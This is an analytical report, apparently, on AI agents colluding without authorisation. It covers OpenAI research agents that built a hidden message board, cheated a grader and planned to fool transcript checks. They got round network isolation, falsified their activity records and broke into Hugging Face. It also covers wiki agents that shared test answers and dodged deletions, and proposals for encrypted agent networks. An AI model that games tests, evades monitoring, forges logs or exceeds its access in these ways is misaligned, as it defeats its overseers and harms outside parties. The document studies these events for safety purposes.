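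Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They needed nothing more, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the grader to check their transcripts too, and to disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag. Much of their later work on the board was meant to fool the transcript check they expected.

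This work led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records showing how the grader worked. They got round OpenAI's network isolation, falsified small parts of their own activity records and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined.

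Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had found no general way past the check they expected.

### How the group organised itself

Wijk and colleagues sorted the board's traffic from 7 to 13 July by searching for the labels agents put at the start of their messages.

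| Kind of message | Number | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | Replies, status updates, warnings, tips |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | Requests for help, notes or a second opinion |
| Results | 6,716 | Findings, test results, offers to share |
| Files | 5,161 | Programs and notes, mostly compressed |
| Coordination | 3,810 | Assignments, plans, holds, vetoes |
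| Automated logs | 3,115 | Reports from programs that agents had left running |

Requests made up a quarter of the traffic and were especially common on the first evening. Many messages were too short for an outsider to follow, yet other agents seemed to understand them at once. The investigators suggest that copies of one model working on similar tasks may already share most of the context they need.

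About ten hours after the first post, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget for it. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its research. The new agent, whose partly redacted name appears as PHASEONE[big], divided the search for ways to fool the grader into projects and told other agents which parts to take. While active, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. The agents it recruited often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

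The group did not depend on this one coordinator, however. PHASEONE[big] gave out some jobs in the Hugging Face attack, but others led it.

Mailboxes spread through both independent invention and copying. On the evening of 9 July, an agent set up a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, and announced this on the board. Nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent, struggling with the huge number of entries on the main board, set up its own mailbox. Its reasoning suggests that it thought the idea was new. The two agents probably found the same solution because they had similar training and faced the same problem, not because they had communicated. Some eight hours later, another agent looked at a mailbox that had just appeared and decided to copy the convention. By 13 July, about 19,500 messages had gone through mailboxes.

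Agents also made rules for things they shared. A job could have an "owner", and agents used HOLD to tell others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write a file that the others needed. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how a teammate had handled an earlier gap, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and wrote that it would hold off on its own changes and monitor the target.

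These rules failed quite often. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied. Another issued a HOLD and then found that somebody had changed its files anyway. A third saw a pattern in when the agents' machines reset and told a team to prepare for the next reset, but its prediction was wrong. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

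### Agents that risked their own tasks

In some of the board's experiments, an agent risked failing its own task. For example, the agents wanted to know what the grader did after an agent submitted its answer, but by then that agent had shut down. An agent could arrange for the information to reach the board after it shut down, but it would never see the result, and a mistake could ruin its score.

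PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to run such experiments. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter told it that it was already poisoned, so it had no score to lose, and that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it would keep its promise, although the investigators are not sure it did. Another volunteer got permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

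Some agents did lose their runs. One tried to force its machine to reset at another agent's urging, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. As minutes passed without a report from it, other agents began to warn the board not to repeat the experiment. At least one sacrifice was useful, because the volunteer's final message revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader.

This behaviour does not fit the economist's model of collusion, in which a seller cooperates today because others can reward or punish it later. An agent that is about to shut down has no later rounds, so its *δ* is effectively zero and, under this model, it should contribute nothing. Yet agents routinely posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators found only a few explicit trades and did not notice any free-riding.

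Agents may have helped one another because they had little to lose. A poisoned agent expected to fail whatever it did, and one that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early because it reasoned that its chances were already near zero. The agent that first proposed reporting on the grader did have something to lose, and minutes before submitting its answer, it removed its own reporting program because it judged the risk to its score too high. Having little to lose doesn't explain all of the helping, since agents with plenty of budget also spent time on other agents' problems.

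### The few that refused

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few acted on that knowledge. One acknowledged this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that stayed out of the attack entirely. It concluded that another agent was probably uploading malicious files to Hugging Face, and decided to avoid what it called malicious activity. A second agent chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

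Agents used the board's own rules to stop one plan. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset, and it asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan. The agent that objected appears to have posted under the same name as the one that had found working Hugging Face credentials, so the same agent may have objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company.

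No agent told a human. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents reasoned that reporting was not their task, while others saw no easy way to reach anyone and did not look for one. An agent that found a leaked private key reported it, but only on the message board.

### Signed messages and a few encrypted files

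Any agent could post under any name. At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, one admitted that it had mixed up two names, posted as another agent and set off an action that agent had not ordered. At 07:33, a coordinating agent called CDA23 published a public key and announced that future go-aheads would need a signature.

Others followed within minutes. By 09:51, at least 19 agents had published keys, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages, 90 of them from CDA23. Agents that found the board after 13 July also started signing their messages.

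However, nothing tied a newly posted key to a particular agent, so an impostor who claimed a name first could have kept it. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

A small part of the traffic was encrypted, but the evidence for this comes from the files. The messages were in abbreviated English that anyone with access could read. Most of the files were compressed, which makes them look like gibberish but can be reversed without a key. Of the 4,489 files whose format the investigators could fully recognise, 28 (about 0.6 per cent) had the format that OpenSSL, a common encryption program, produces when it encrypts a file with a password. Wijk and colleagues list the format but do not discuss what the files contained or whom the encryption was meant to keep out.

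OpenAI also describes agents using encryption outside the message board. One agent encrypted a private archive it had taken, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page on Hugging Face. Other agents publicly posted secret data from Hugging Face's systems, and separate agents later downloaded and decrypted it. Agents could therefore pass encrypted material to one another through a public site. Neither account describes two agents conversing in encrypted messages.

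### Why the agents worked together

Both accounts start with tasks that had no honest solution. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so on average each came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, so its agents rarely gave up.

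It is less clear whether agents joined the board because their tasks were impossible. Agents also tend to work longer on hard problems, which gives them more time to find the board, and OpenAI found that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join. A tester could separate the two effects by giving agents solvable and unsolvable tasks and running them all for the same time.

An impossible task might lead an agent to look for a way to cheat, but OpenAI attributes the agent's asking others for help mainly to training. Its leading models learn to divide up work through an official messaging tool. When OpenAI reviewed past training runs, it found rare cases in which agents communicated through improvised channels while the tool was switched off. An agent might leave a note in shared storage as a memory aid, and another might find it and infer that other agents were present.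 Training then reinforced the habit of communicating this way. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

The research model's training also overlapped with the first message board. Replacing the server erased the old messages but not anything the model had learned while the board existed. That may partly explain why the second board grew so fast. This explanation rests on OpenAI's reading of past runs. A better test would be to train the same model without the messaging tool and see whether its agents still left each other notes.

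Agents also adopted goals from one another. Wijk and colleagues had a model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it.
- 89 wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts.
- 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help their peers or the "collective".

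Most of them therefore expected the attack to help with their own tasks, even though the idea came from the board, but many had no clear account of how. The instructions in ExploitGym forbade the shortcuts they were looking for, but once they reached the board they also received requests from peers, which they may have treated as instructions. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings.

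About 700 agents joining an attack is also less remarkable than 700 people joining one. Nearly all of the agents were copies of one model and had read the same board, so they were likely to find the same arguments convincing.

### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them file fragments, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). This was too much to read in six days, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

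Those agents made errors that the team sometimes caught late, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one summary, an agent's plainly deceptive act did not come across as deceptive. The team saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about collusion might make the model more inclined to protect other agents.

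This affects some findings more than others. The message count comes from ordinary text searches, although the analysis agents wrote most of the search rules. The figure of about 700 attackers and the list of motives depend on the model's judgement. The quoted messages are the strongest evidence, because readers can judge them for themselves.

The records seem nearly complete. When the team picked 100 messages at random, they could link 99 to an agent in their collection. However, at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified records of what the agent had done. All the forgeries they found were small, obvious tests, and the team might have missed a skilful one.

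The investigators also depended on OpenAI, which chose the period they studied, supplied the data and could remove confidential details. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about 400,000 dollars. They disclose that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies and that this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Their investigation did not cover the first board in May, OpenAI's response or the period after 13 July, so the public account of these comes mainly from OpenAI.

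### The warnings OpenAI missed

According to OpenAI, in late May one of its teams saw an agent using the first message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as an improvised message board. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

After the server failed on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff fixed the flaw and rebuilt the server, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not recognise that there was a message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

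An alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems finally led the company to stop the agents. This was eleven days after the second board began and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Staff did not connect the two incidents until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

OpenAI now monitors its models' chains of thought more widely. It claims that its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This seems plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and about the board. But it is easier to detect an incident one has already studied. The 27 June alert also reached people who learned that the agents were exchanging messages and still let them continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on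 it.

OpenAI also tested safeguards that it uses in its products but had not applied to these runs. In preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked. When a model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product, it broke into infrastructure at less than 1 per cent of the original rate. OpenAI tested these safeguards against attacks and does not report whether they would also have kept agents from talking to one another.

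### The wiki

On 4 September, collusion.wiki published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, in which Sydney Von Arx and three co-authors presented evidence of another message board. They found about 18,000 posts by AI agents under more than 3,700 names. Most were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade.

The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, and only 65 seconds for a later question. It did not know the later questions in advance. But many agents had the same questions, so one that had already seen them could tell the others what they were, and the others could then use the break to find the answers.

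The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they found a way to write to it. They tried to edit another wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on DseWiki on 24 May. For about three weeks they mostly posted lists of useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, and agents began to address one another directly, asking for answers and pooling results. They made about 13,000 edits in the next seven days, more than two-thirds of the total. They also shared ways of getting round other restrictions.

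The wiki's administrator began deleting the agents' pages. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the deletions were going in alphabetical order and saved a backup on a page whose name began with ZZZ so it would last longer. Agents also tried to impersonate the site's moderators.

The posts stopped on 22 June, after edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. A few more appeared on 1 and 2 July.

### Whether the wiki agents were OpenAI's

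The agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence of a link to OpenAI, since anyone can choose such a name. About 98.5 per cent of their edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI relies heavily on Azure, but so do many other companies.

A better clue is that, within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a visit from addresses that OpenAI lists as belonging to ChatGPT's tool for fetching web pages. It would be odd for agents built on another company's models to produce this pattern repeatedly.

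It is harder to show that OpenAI itself was running the agents, because a customer could have rented its models. Von Arx and her co-authors cite visits to the wiki as evidence that it was. From 21 June, 13 internet addresses registered to OpenAI opened the wiki's pages in a way that looked like human browsing, and 42 others behaved very similarly. The agents stopped a day after the first of these visits. On 26 June, 33 of the addresses visited the site. The first version of the report called the addresses "OpenAI-related", while collusion.wiki later attributed them to OpenAI employees.

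The visits alone don't prove that the agents were running inside OpenAI, since the company might also have investigated a customer's agents and cut off the account. The authors reply that running thousands of agents for six weeks would have been an unusual expense for an outsider, that the tasks resemble material for training or testing a model, and that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. The evidence that these were OpenAI's models is strong, while the evidence that they were running inside the company is good but circumstantial.

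Neither report of 26 August explicitly mentions the wiki, as collusion.wiki notes. However, several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the Hugging Face case had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. This fits the timing of the wiki posts but does not confirm who ran the agents that wrote them. Von Arx and her co-authors believe the wiki agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

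### Whether the agents colluded

The agents in the Hugging Face case colluded, if collusion is coordination that serves the group and that the agents' principals do not allow. Their actions depended on one another's messages. Hundreds of agents dropped other work and joined the attack after one posted a working method on the board, and they could not have known that method just from running on the same model. Their common goal was to pass tests they could not pass honestly. OpenAI had not allowed this coordination, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the channels as unauthorised.

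Some agents used the board to look for the solution that the test intended, which was still collusion against the examiner.

For the wiki, Von Arx and her co-authors similarly define collusion as agents working together to do better on a task by means the developers didn't intend. The posts after 16 June clearly meet this definition if the developers meant to block writing to the web, as the authors infer. The earlier lists of links are a weaker case, because an agent may post links as notes for itself, which is coordination only if other agents use them.

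Encryption did little to hide either group, because the first board was on OpenAI's own server in readable text and the wiki was open to anyone with a browser. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about how to avoid human notice.

Both boards were closed channels mainly because the people responsible for the agents did not know about them or did not look closely. This was only partly true of the package server after 27 June, by which time OpenAI's responders had seen what the agents were using it for. The wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages by 19 June, two days before the first recorded visit from an OpenAI address, but could not stop the agents from posting more.

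## Do secret networks of agents already have what they need?

OpenAI could stop the agents on its message board because it ran all of them, but nobody has that power over agents that belong to thousands of different people. People grew more worried about such agents in early 2026, when some seemed to ask for a way to talk without humans watching.

### Moltbook and the calls for encryption

Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI, launched Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, in late January 2026. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now*, the site works much like Reddit, except that agents post and humans watch. An agent can join only if its user signs it up. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free assistant program that people connect to a model of their choice.

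Within days, agents were discussing privacy. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that one agent complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", and that others proposed a language only agents would use. According to Gizmodo, some suggested an end-to-end encrypted platform. One agent claimed to have built it, but there seemed to be nothing at the address when Gizmodo visited.

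The press coverage of Moltbook was alarming. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a science website's headline about a "total purge" of humanity and Elon Musk's remark that this was the start of the singularity. Kahn also reports that a researcher investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. The researcher traced two to human accounts that were marketing AI messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

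### How many of the agents were agents

Moltbook's homepage at one point displayed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Other counts are much lower. Tran (2026) reports in *Lessons from Moltbook* that the security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected, and that the records suggested only 17,000 people owned about 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of 88 each. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) collected about 93 per cent of the site's posts and found 175,036 distinct agents in its data.

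Some posts may not have come from agents. 404 Media reported that the exposed database let anyone take over an agent and post whatever they liked. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, told Fortune (2026) that the site probably held a mix of posts written by humans, by AI, and by AI on topics a human had chosen.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to use timing to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while human prompting will make the intervals less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per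 cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

These percentages are unreliable estimates of how many agents acted alone. If an agent wakes every four hours with no human involved and posts on a random fraction *p* of those occasions, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of them. The site also went down for 44 hours in early February. Unless the calculation leaves out that outage, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours could end up in the human group, because nine gaps of four hours and one of 48 give a coefficient of about 1.6.

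*Form Without Function* (2026) adds to the doubt. Of the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of its data, 99 had irregular timing, but their median gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds. No human types that fast. (A script that floods a site on its owner's orders isn't an autonomous agent either.)

Li used the outage to check the method, but the reported results conflict. In one passage, Li says human-run accounts returned first, because 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. In another, Li says accounts with regular timing resumed before human operators did.

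The findings about particular accounts are firmer. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments, nearly all on one day, and when they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person probably ran all four, although their comments were more varied than one would expect from a single operator. If so, a human with a script coordinated the accounts.

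Li could not determine where the secret-language posts came from and classed their origin as mixed. Their share of all posts fell from 0.75 per cent before the outage to 0.48 per cent after it, a much smaller drop than for most of the site's other viral themes. Humans promoted the most famous examples, but some agents may well have written such posts unprompted.

Some of the agents were clearly running by themselves, including three studied by Lewis (2026) in *Autoreflection* whose timing rules out direct human control. But even an agent that nobody is prompting follows instructions someone wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners' configuration files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona.

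### The chatbots of 2017

The fear of machines with a secret language had already come up in 2017, when researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that score well. The score rewarded good deals but not good English, so the chatbots drifted into shorthand. In Kahn's example, "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else".

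The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted chatbots that could bargain with people, and they carried on with the project. Newspapers wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the chatbots down in fright. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Kahn that Moltbook felt like watching the same film again.

The Facebook chatbots had a working code but did not use it for secrecy, while the Moltbook agents discussed secrecy in ordinary English and, as far as anyone has shown, did not produce a working code.

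Kahn attributes the difference to how the models learned. The Facebook chatbots were still in training, and the shorthand helped them score higher. The models on Moltbook no longer learned from what they did, so when one asked for a private channel, it was probably just writing what a bot on a site for bots would be likely to write.

This explains Moltbook well, but it is less reassuring about later agents. An OpenClaw agent can change its own memory files even though its model stays fixed. OpenAI attributes its agents' improvised message boards partly to reinforcement learning that rewarded working together, which makes those agents more like the chatbots of 2017 than like Moltbook's. Batra partly anticipated this. He told Kahn that researchers wanted reinforcement learning to play a much larger role, and Kahn thought agents trained that way might well develop private ways of communicating.

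### What the messaging services offer

Agents can choose from many private channels. The best known may be AgentDM, a hosted service that agents connect to through A2A or MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for linking agents to outside tools. A directory listing describes group channels and two tools, one for sending a message to another agent by its alias and one for reading incoming messages. AgentDM has a free tier, and paid plans start at $5 a month.

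AgentDM says in its FAQ that it does not "monitor, filter, scan, or moderate message content". It could probably still read messages, though, because the sending tool passes their text to AgentDM's server, where it should arrive in readable form unless the agents encrypted it first. AgentDM also offers to link conversations to a team's Slack channel, which would let the humans on the team follow them.

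ClaudeConnect is harder to assess. It became known through a Moltbook post by an agent whose owner had made the app. People who cite it as a warning say that the agent decides what to pass on to its owner, but their account is second-hand and does not establish what ClaudeConnect encrypts, what it logs or how many agents use it. Even if they are right, the owner's machine would still have to handle each message in readable form.

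Several smaller projects do claim end-to-end encryption. AgentChannel offers encrypted channels for coding agents and describes its relay as "zero-knowledge". *AgentMesh*, by cerbug45, promises "WhatsApp-style" messaging with temporary keys, so that someone who steals a key later cannot open old messages. The marketplace that distributes AgentMesh gives it a "Warn" label in its audit. The encryption claims come from the projects' makers and are little evidence of how well the encryption is built.

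The other details suggest that most makers had ordinary uses in mind. claw-link stores encrypted messages for up to seven days when an agent is offline, but it also lets the owner read the chat logs, cap spending and step in. hcom encrypts traffic between the devices of a single operator, who can presumably read all of it. AGNTCY (2026), which builds infrastructure for agents, aims to keep messages confidential even when they cross machines that the users don't trust. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), a single-author draft specification, combines encryption with governance rules.

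The vendor HOL has a service aimed at Moltbook's agents that lets them send end-to-end encrypted messages over a network called XMTP. The agents don't have to manage keys, because HOL's broker derives an identity for each agent from the agent's identifier. If the broker can also derive an agent's secret key, it can read that agent's messages, and the encryption isn't really end-to-end.

There is almost no public data on how much agents use these tools. One of the few figures comes from the directory page for ClawChat (2026), an encrypted messaging add-on for OpenClaw, which showed four installs. The directory may not count every copy, but this evidence doesn't suggest that agents are moving to private channels in large numbers.

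### The argument that the infrastructure exists

A forum post from June 2026 bases an argument on these separate products. It is about "private agent networks", which are populations of agents, often with many owners, that communicate through channels no single monitor sees, remember what they learn, copy useful behaviour from one another, and act in the world through tools, payments and hired humans. The post summarises a longer document, and its author discloses that a language model helped to draft it.

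On this view, every part needed for a secret network of agents is already on the market or available to developers, the parts reinforce one another, and the agents able to use them keep improving. This is not a claim that such a network exists. A handful of bottlenecks remain, and the useful question is when they will be overcome.

**A large population.** The post puts Moltbook at roughly 200,000 verified agents and cites a market forecast of 2.2 billion agents worldwide by 2030. The first figure is the same order of magnitude as the 175,036 in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*. But only agents that can find one another and have some reason to cooperate count towards a network, and Moltbook's agents barely conversed. Li found that 93.8 per cent of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that when one agent commented on another's post, the other almost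 never commented on one of the first agent's posts in return.

The services' own pages support the premise that agents have private channels, as long as "private" means that the relay can't read the messages. Each owner can still inspect what their own agent sends and receives. The premise is also weaker than it sounds, because no single monitor sees everyone's email either.

The premise that agents have **lasting memory** has the best support. Lewis describes how an OpenClaw agent keeps its history in MEMORY.md and its character in SOUL.md, and loads both each time it starts. HEARTBEAT.md starts it on a schedule, so it can keep working while its owner sleeps. The memory is also easy to inspect, because it is stored in text files on the owner's machine or a rented one.

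An agent's memory also lasts only as long as somebody keeps the agent running. Of 629 accounts that Li first classed as autonomous, 474 did not post again in the following days. The post also acknowledges that in a British government test, frontier models managed many of the steps needed to copy themselves but were not yet a credible threat.

The evidence on whether agents copy one another is mixed. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reviews the research on Moltbook and reports that agents there adapted very little to one another. In controlled experiments, however, groups of language models readily form shared conventions, and a committed minority can overturn them. The paper's own tests suggest that a group's norms can sway an agent that hasn't adopted them. Once one agent revealed personal information, later ones went further and added family details that nobody had asked for. This is bad for owners'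 privacy, but it is also a problem for the idea of a secret network, which needs members that can keep a secret.

Many of the agents on Moltbook could already act outside it. Tran lists access to email, calendars and files and, with permission, the ability to run commands on the owner's computer. Payment is much less developed. According to the post, public records for one agent's digital wallet show 45 payments of a tenth of a cent from 15 customers. These add up to 4.5 cents, though the post gives the earnings as about 3.5 cents. The agent had spent about 156 dollars on computing, and a single backer covered the difference. So an agent can take payment from strangers, but this one earned far too little to support itself.

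Reid and colleagues' regulatory framework supports the premise that these agents have no single owner. Because companies can profit when their agents collude, the framework relies on an agreement that requires companies to share their monitoring of agents. A loose population of consumers' agents has no such agreement.

However, many owners can still depend on one company. Moltbook's operators took the site offline for 44 hours and reset every agent's login, and no agent could post there until somebody reconnected it. Model providers, cloud hosts and payment firms could also cut off many owners' agents.

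### Tasks that the world checks

Much of the argument depends on the distinction between verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Making a payment is verifiable because the payment either clears or doesn't. Writing a long-term business plan is unverifiable because there is no such test, and judging the plan takes much the same skill as writing it. On this argument, coordination should grow first in verifiable tasks such as breaking into computers, opening accounts and acquiring money.

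Suppose 100 agents try a problem independently, and each has a 2 per cent chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If trying an answer shows whether it works, the group can immediately identify any correct one and copy it. If the agents can only use judgement to check the answers, they have on average two right answers and 98 wrong ones, with no good way to tell which are right.

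Agents also don't need to trust a stranger's working method if they can easily test it themselves, though they have to take strategic advice on faith. The group can improve without any member having a plan, because agents that earn more than they spend keep running and the rest stop, so profitable behaviour accumulates. This process has been called "digital Darwinism".

OpenAI's agents behaved much as this would predict. They could produce the flags, which a program checked, within hours. They also expected a second check whose result they could not see, and after days of work they had found no general way past it.

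But the post's reasoning has two gaps. Selection works only if failing agents stop, and the agent in the post's example kept going because a human paid its bills. The post also cites price coordination by Claude Opus 4.6 in Andon Labs' simulated vending business as coordination without messages, but in at least one run the model recruited a rival to its price scheme by email.

The other gap is that coordination partly depends on judgement. An agent can check that a payment has cleared, but it cannot check in the same way whether a stranger offering to share the proceeds is honest, another agent, or a police officer. This would be a serious obstacle on a site where anyone could post as anyone. It matters less when partners can exchange small, checkable favours one at a time.

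### Parts that nobody has put together

The author's main reservation is that nobody has shown that the existing parts can work together as a network. Different people built them for different reasons.

Suppose that of 175,000 agents, half have lasting memory, a tenth have a private messaging tool, and a tenth can make payments. If these traits were independent, about 875 agents would have all three. If those agents were split evenly among five messaging services that don't connect to each other, each agent could reach fewer than 200 others. The true overlap is probably larger, because enthusiasts who install one tool tend to install the rest, but agents with all three could still be a small fraction of the total.

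One counterargument is that these tools are getting easier to connect. AgentDM works with any agent that supports MCP, and an owner can install many of the tools with one command. Researchers are also working on the harder problem of connecting agents with different owners. *AEP* (2026) proposes a design for "open private agent networks", in which such agents cooperate while each keeps control of its memory and skills. The design aims to make these networks accountable, and its requirements include authorisation, auditing and releasing as little information as possible. *AEP* also argues that existing systems with strong coordination, such as Moltbook, typically rely on shared governance and trust that independently owned agents don't have. This suggests that getting such agents to work together was still an unsolved research problem in November 2026.

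I find the objection stronger than the reply for now,

 because a tool that nobody has connected to anything cannot coordinate agents. It is only a statement about the present, however. Moltbook itself went from a prototype to more than 37,000 registered agents in a matter of days.

### Easier to confirm than to refute

One verified case of agents plotting on a private relay would confirm much of the thesis, but refuting it would take evidence, gathered over months, that no agents do this anywhere, even on channels that outsiders cannot read. The author acknowledges this imbalance and treats it as a reason to be careful with the thesis.

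The post still relies on the imbalance in one place. It argues, correctly, that failing to see hidden coordination is weak evidence against it, and also that such coordination is more likely to have occurred the longer the infrastructure persists. The chance that something has happened at least once can only grow with time, but it may start near zero. At one chance in 10,000 per month, it is only about 0.1 per cent after a year.

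A search that finds no collusion should slightly lower the estimated chance that it is happening. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that agents are colluding on some service, and runs a search that would catch them one time in five. If the search finds nothing, her estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. Repeated or better searches that also found nothing would lower it further.

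The thesis is also more testable than the imbalance suggests, because owners can read their own agents' messages. If researchers examined the logs of 3,000 randomly chosen agents and found no collusion, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one agent in 1,000 was colluding in a way the logs would show. Volunteers would not be a random sample, since owners who wanted their agents to collude would be unlikely to take part. But a survey of volunteers could still show whether agents use private channels, and for what.

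### Shared blind spots

Most agents run on models from a handful of companies, and those models tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand agents may therefore be worth far fewer than a thousand independent ones. The author accepts this for tasks that need judgement, where agreement among similar agents can be mistaken for independent confirmation, but argues that similar agents still gain from trying different methods and tools on tasks where results can be tested in practice.

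Adding agents still helps when they share a blind spot, but it helps less. Suppose the 100 agents with a 2 per cent chance each share a blind spot covering half of all problems, which none of them can solve. To keep the same average, each agent must have a 4 per cent chance on the rest. The group's chance of success then falls from 87 per cent to about 49 per cent, and adding more agents cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

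Similarity also helps agents understand and persuade one another, as it probably did on OpenAI's board. A network of very different agents would have fewer shared blind spots but might have more trouble agreeing.

### Talk of privacy as imitation

Language models learn from human writing, including science fiction about conspiring robots, forum posts asking other users to move to private messages, and probably news coverage of the 2017 chatbots. Kahn concludes that Moltbook's agents were most likely mimicking such writing when they asked for encryption, and that each request prompted agents that read it to post similar ones.

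An agent with access to email and files can do damage even if it is only imitating a plotter, a point Kahn partly grants. But an imitator is less likely to go further, because an agent playing a part on a forum has little reason to install a messaging tool, find a partner and keep the arrangement going for months.

Researchers could test this by giving a working encrypted channel to agents that post about privacy and recording whether they use it, and for what. The newer models in Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment always accepted a neutrally described private channel, so a lack of willingness may not be the obstacle. However, accepting an offer takes much less initiative than setting up a channel unasked.

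### How far the message boards bear on networks with many owners

The message boards of 2026 are the best evidence that agents will coordinate at scale without permission, but they arose under conditions that a network of consumers' agents would mostly lack.

| | Board behind the Hugging Face attack | Network with many owners |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nearly all copies of one model | Models from several companies |
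| Work | The same test, with the same obstacles | Different jobs for different people |
| Place to write | A server the agents already used | A service the agents would have to agree on |
| Cost of computing | OpenAI paid | Each owner pays |
| Power to stop everyone | OpenAI | Nobody, though a large provider could stop many |
| Records | Nearly complete, in one company's hands | Scattered among the owners |

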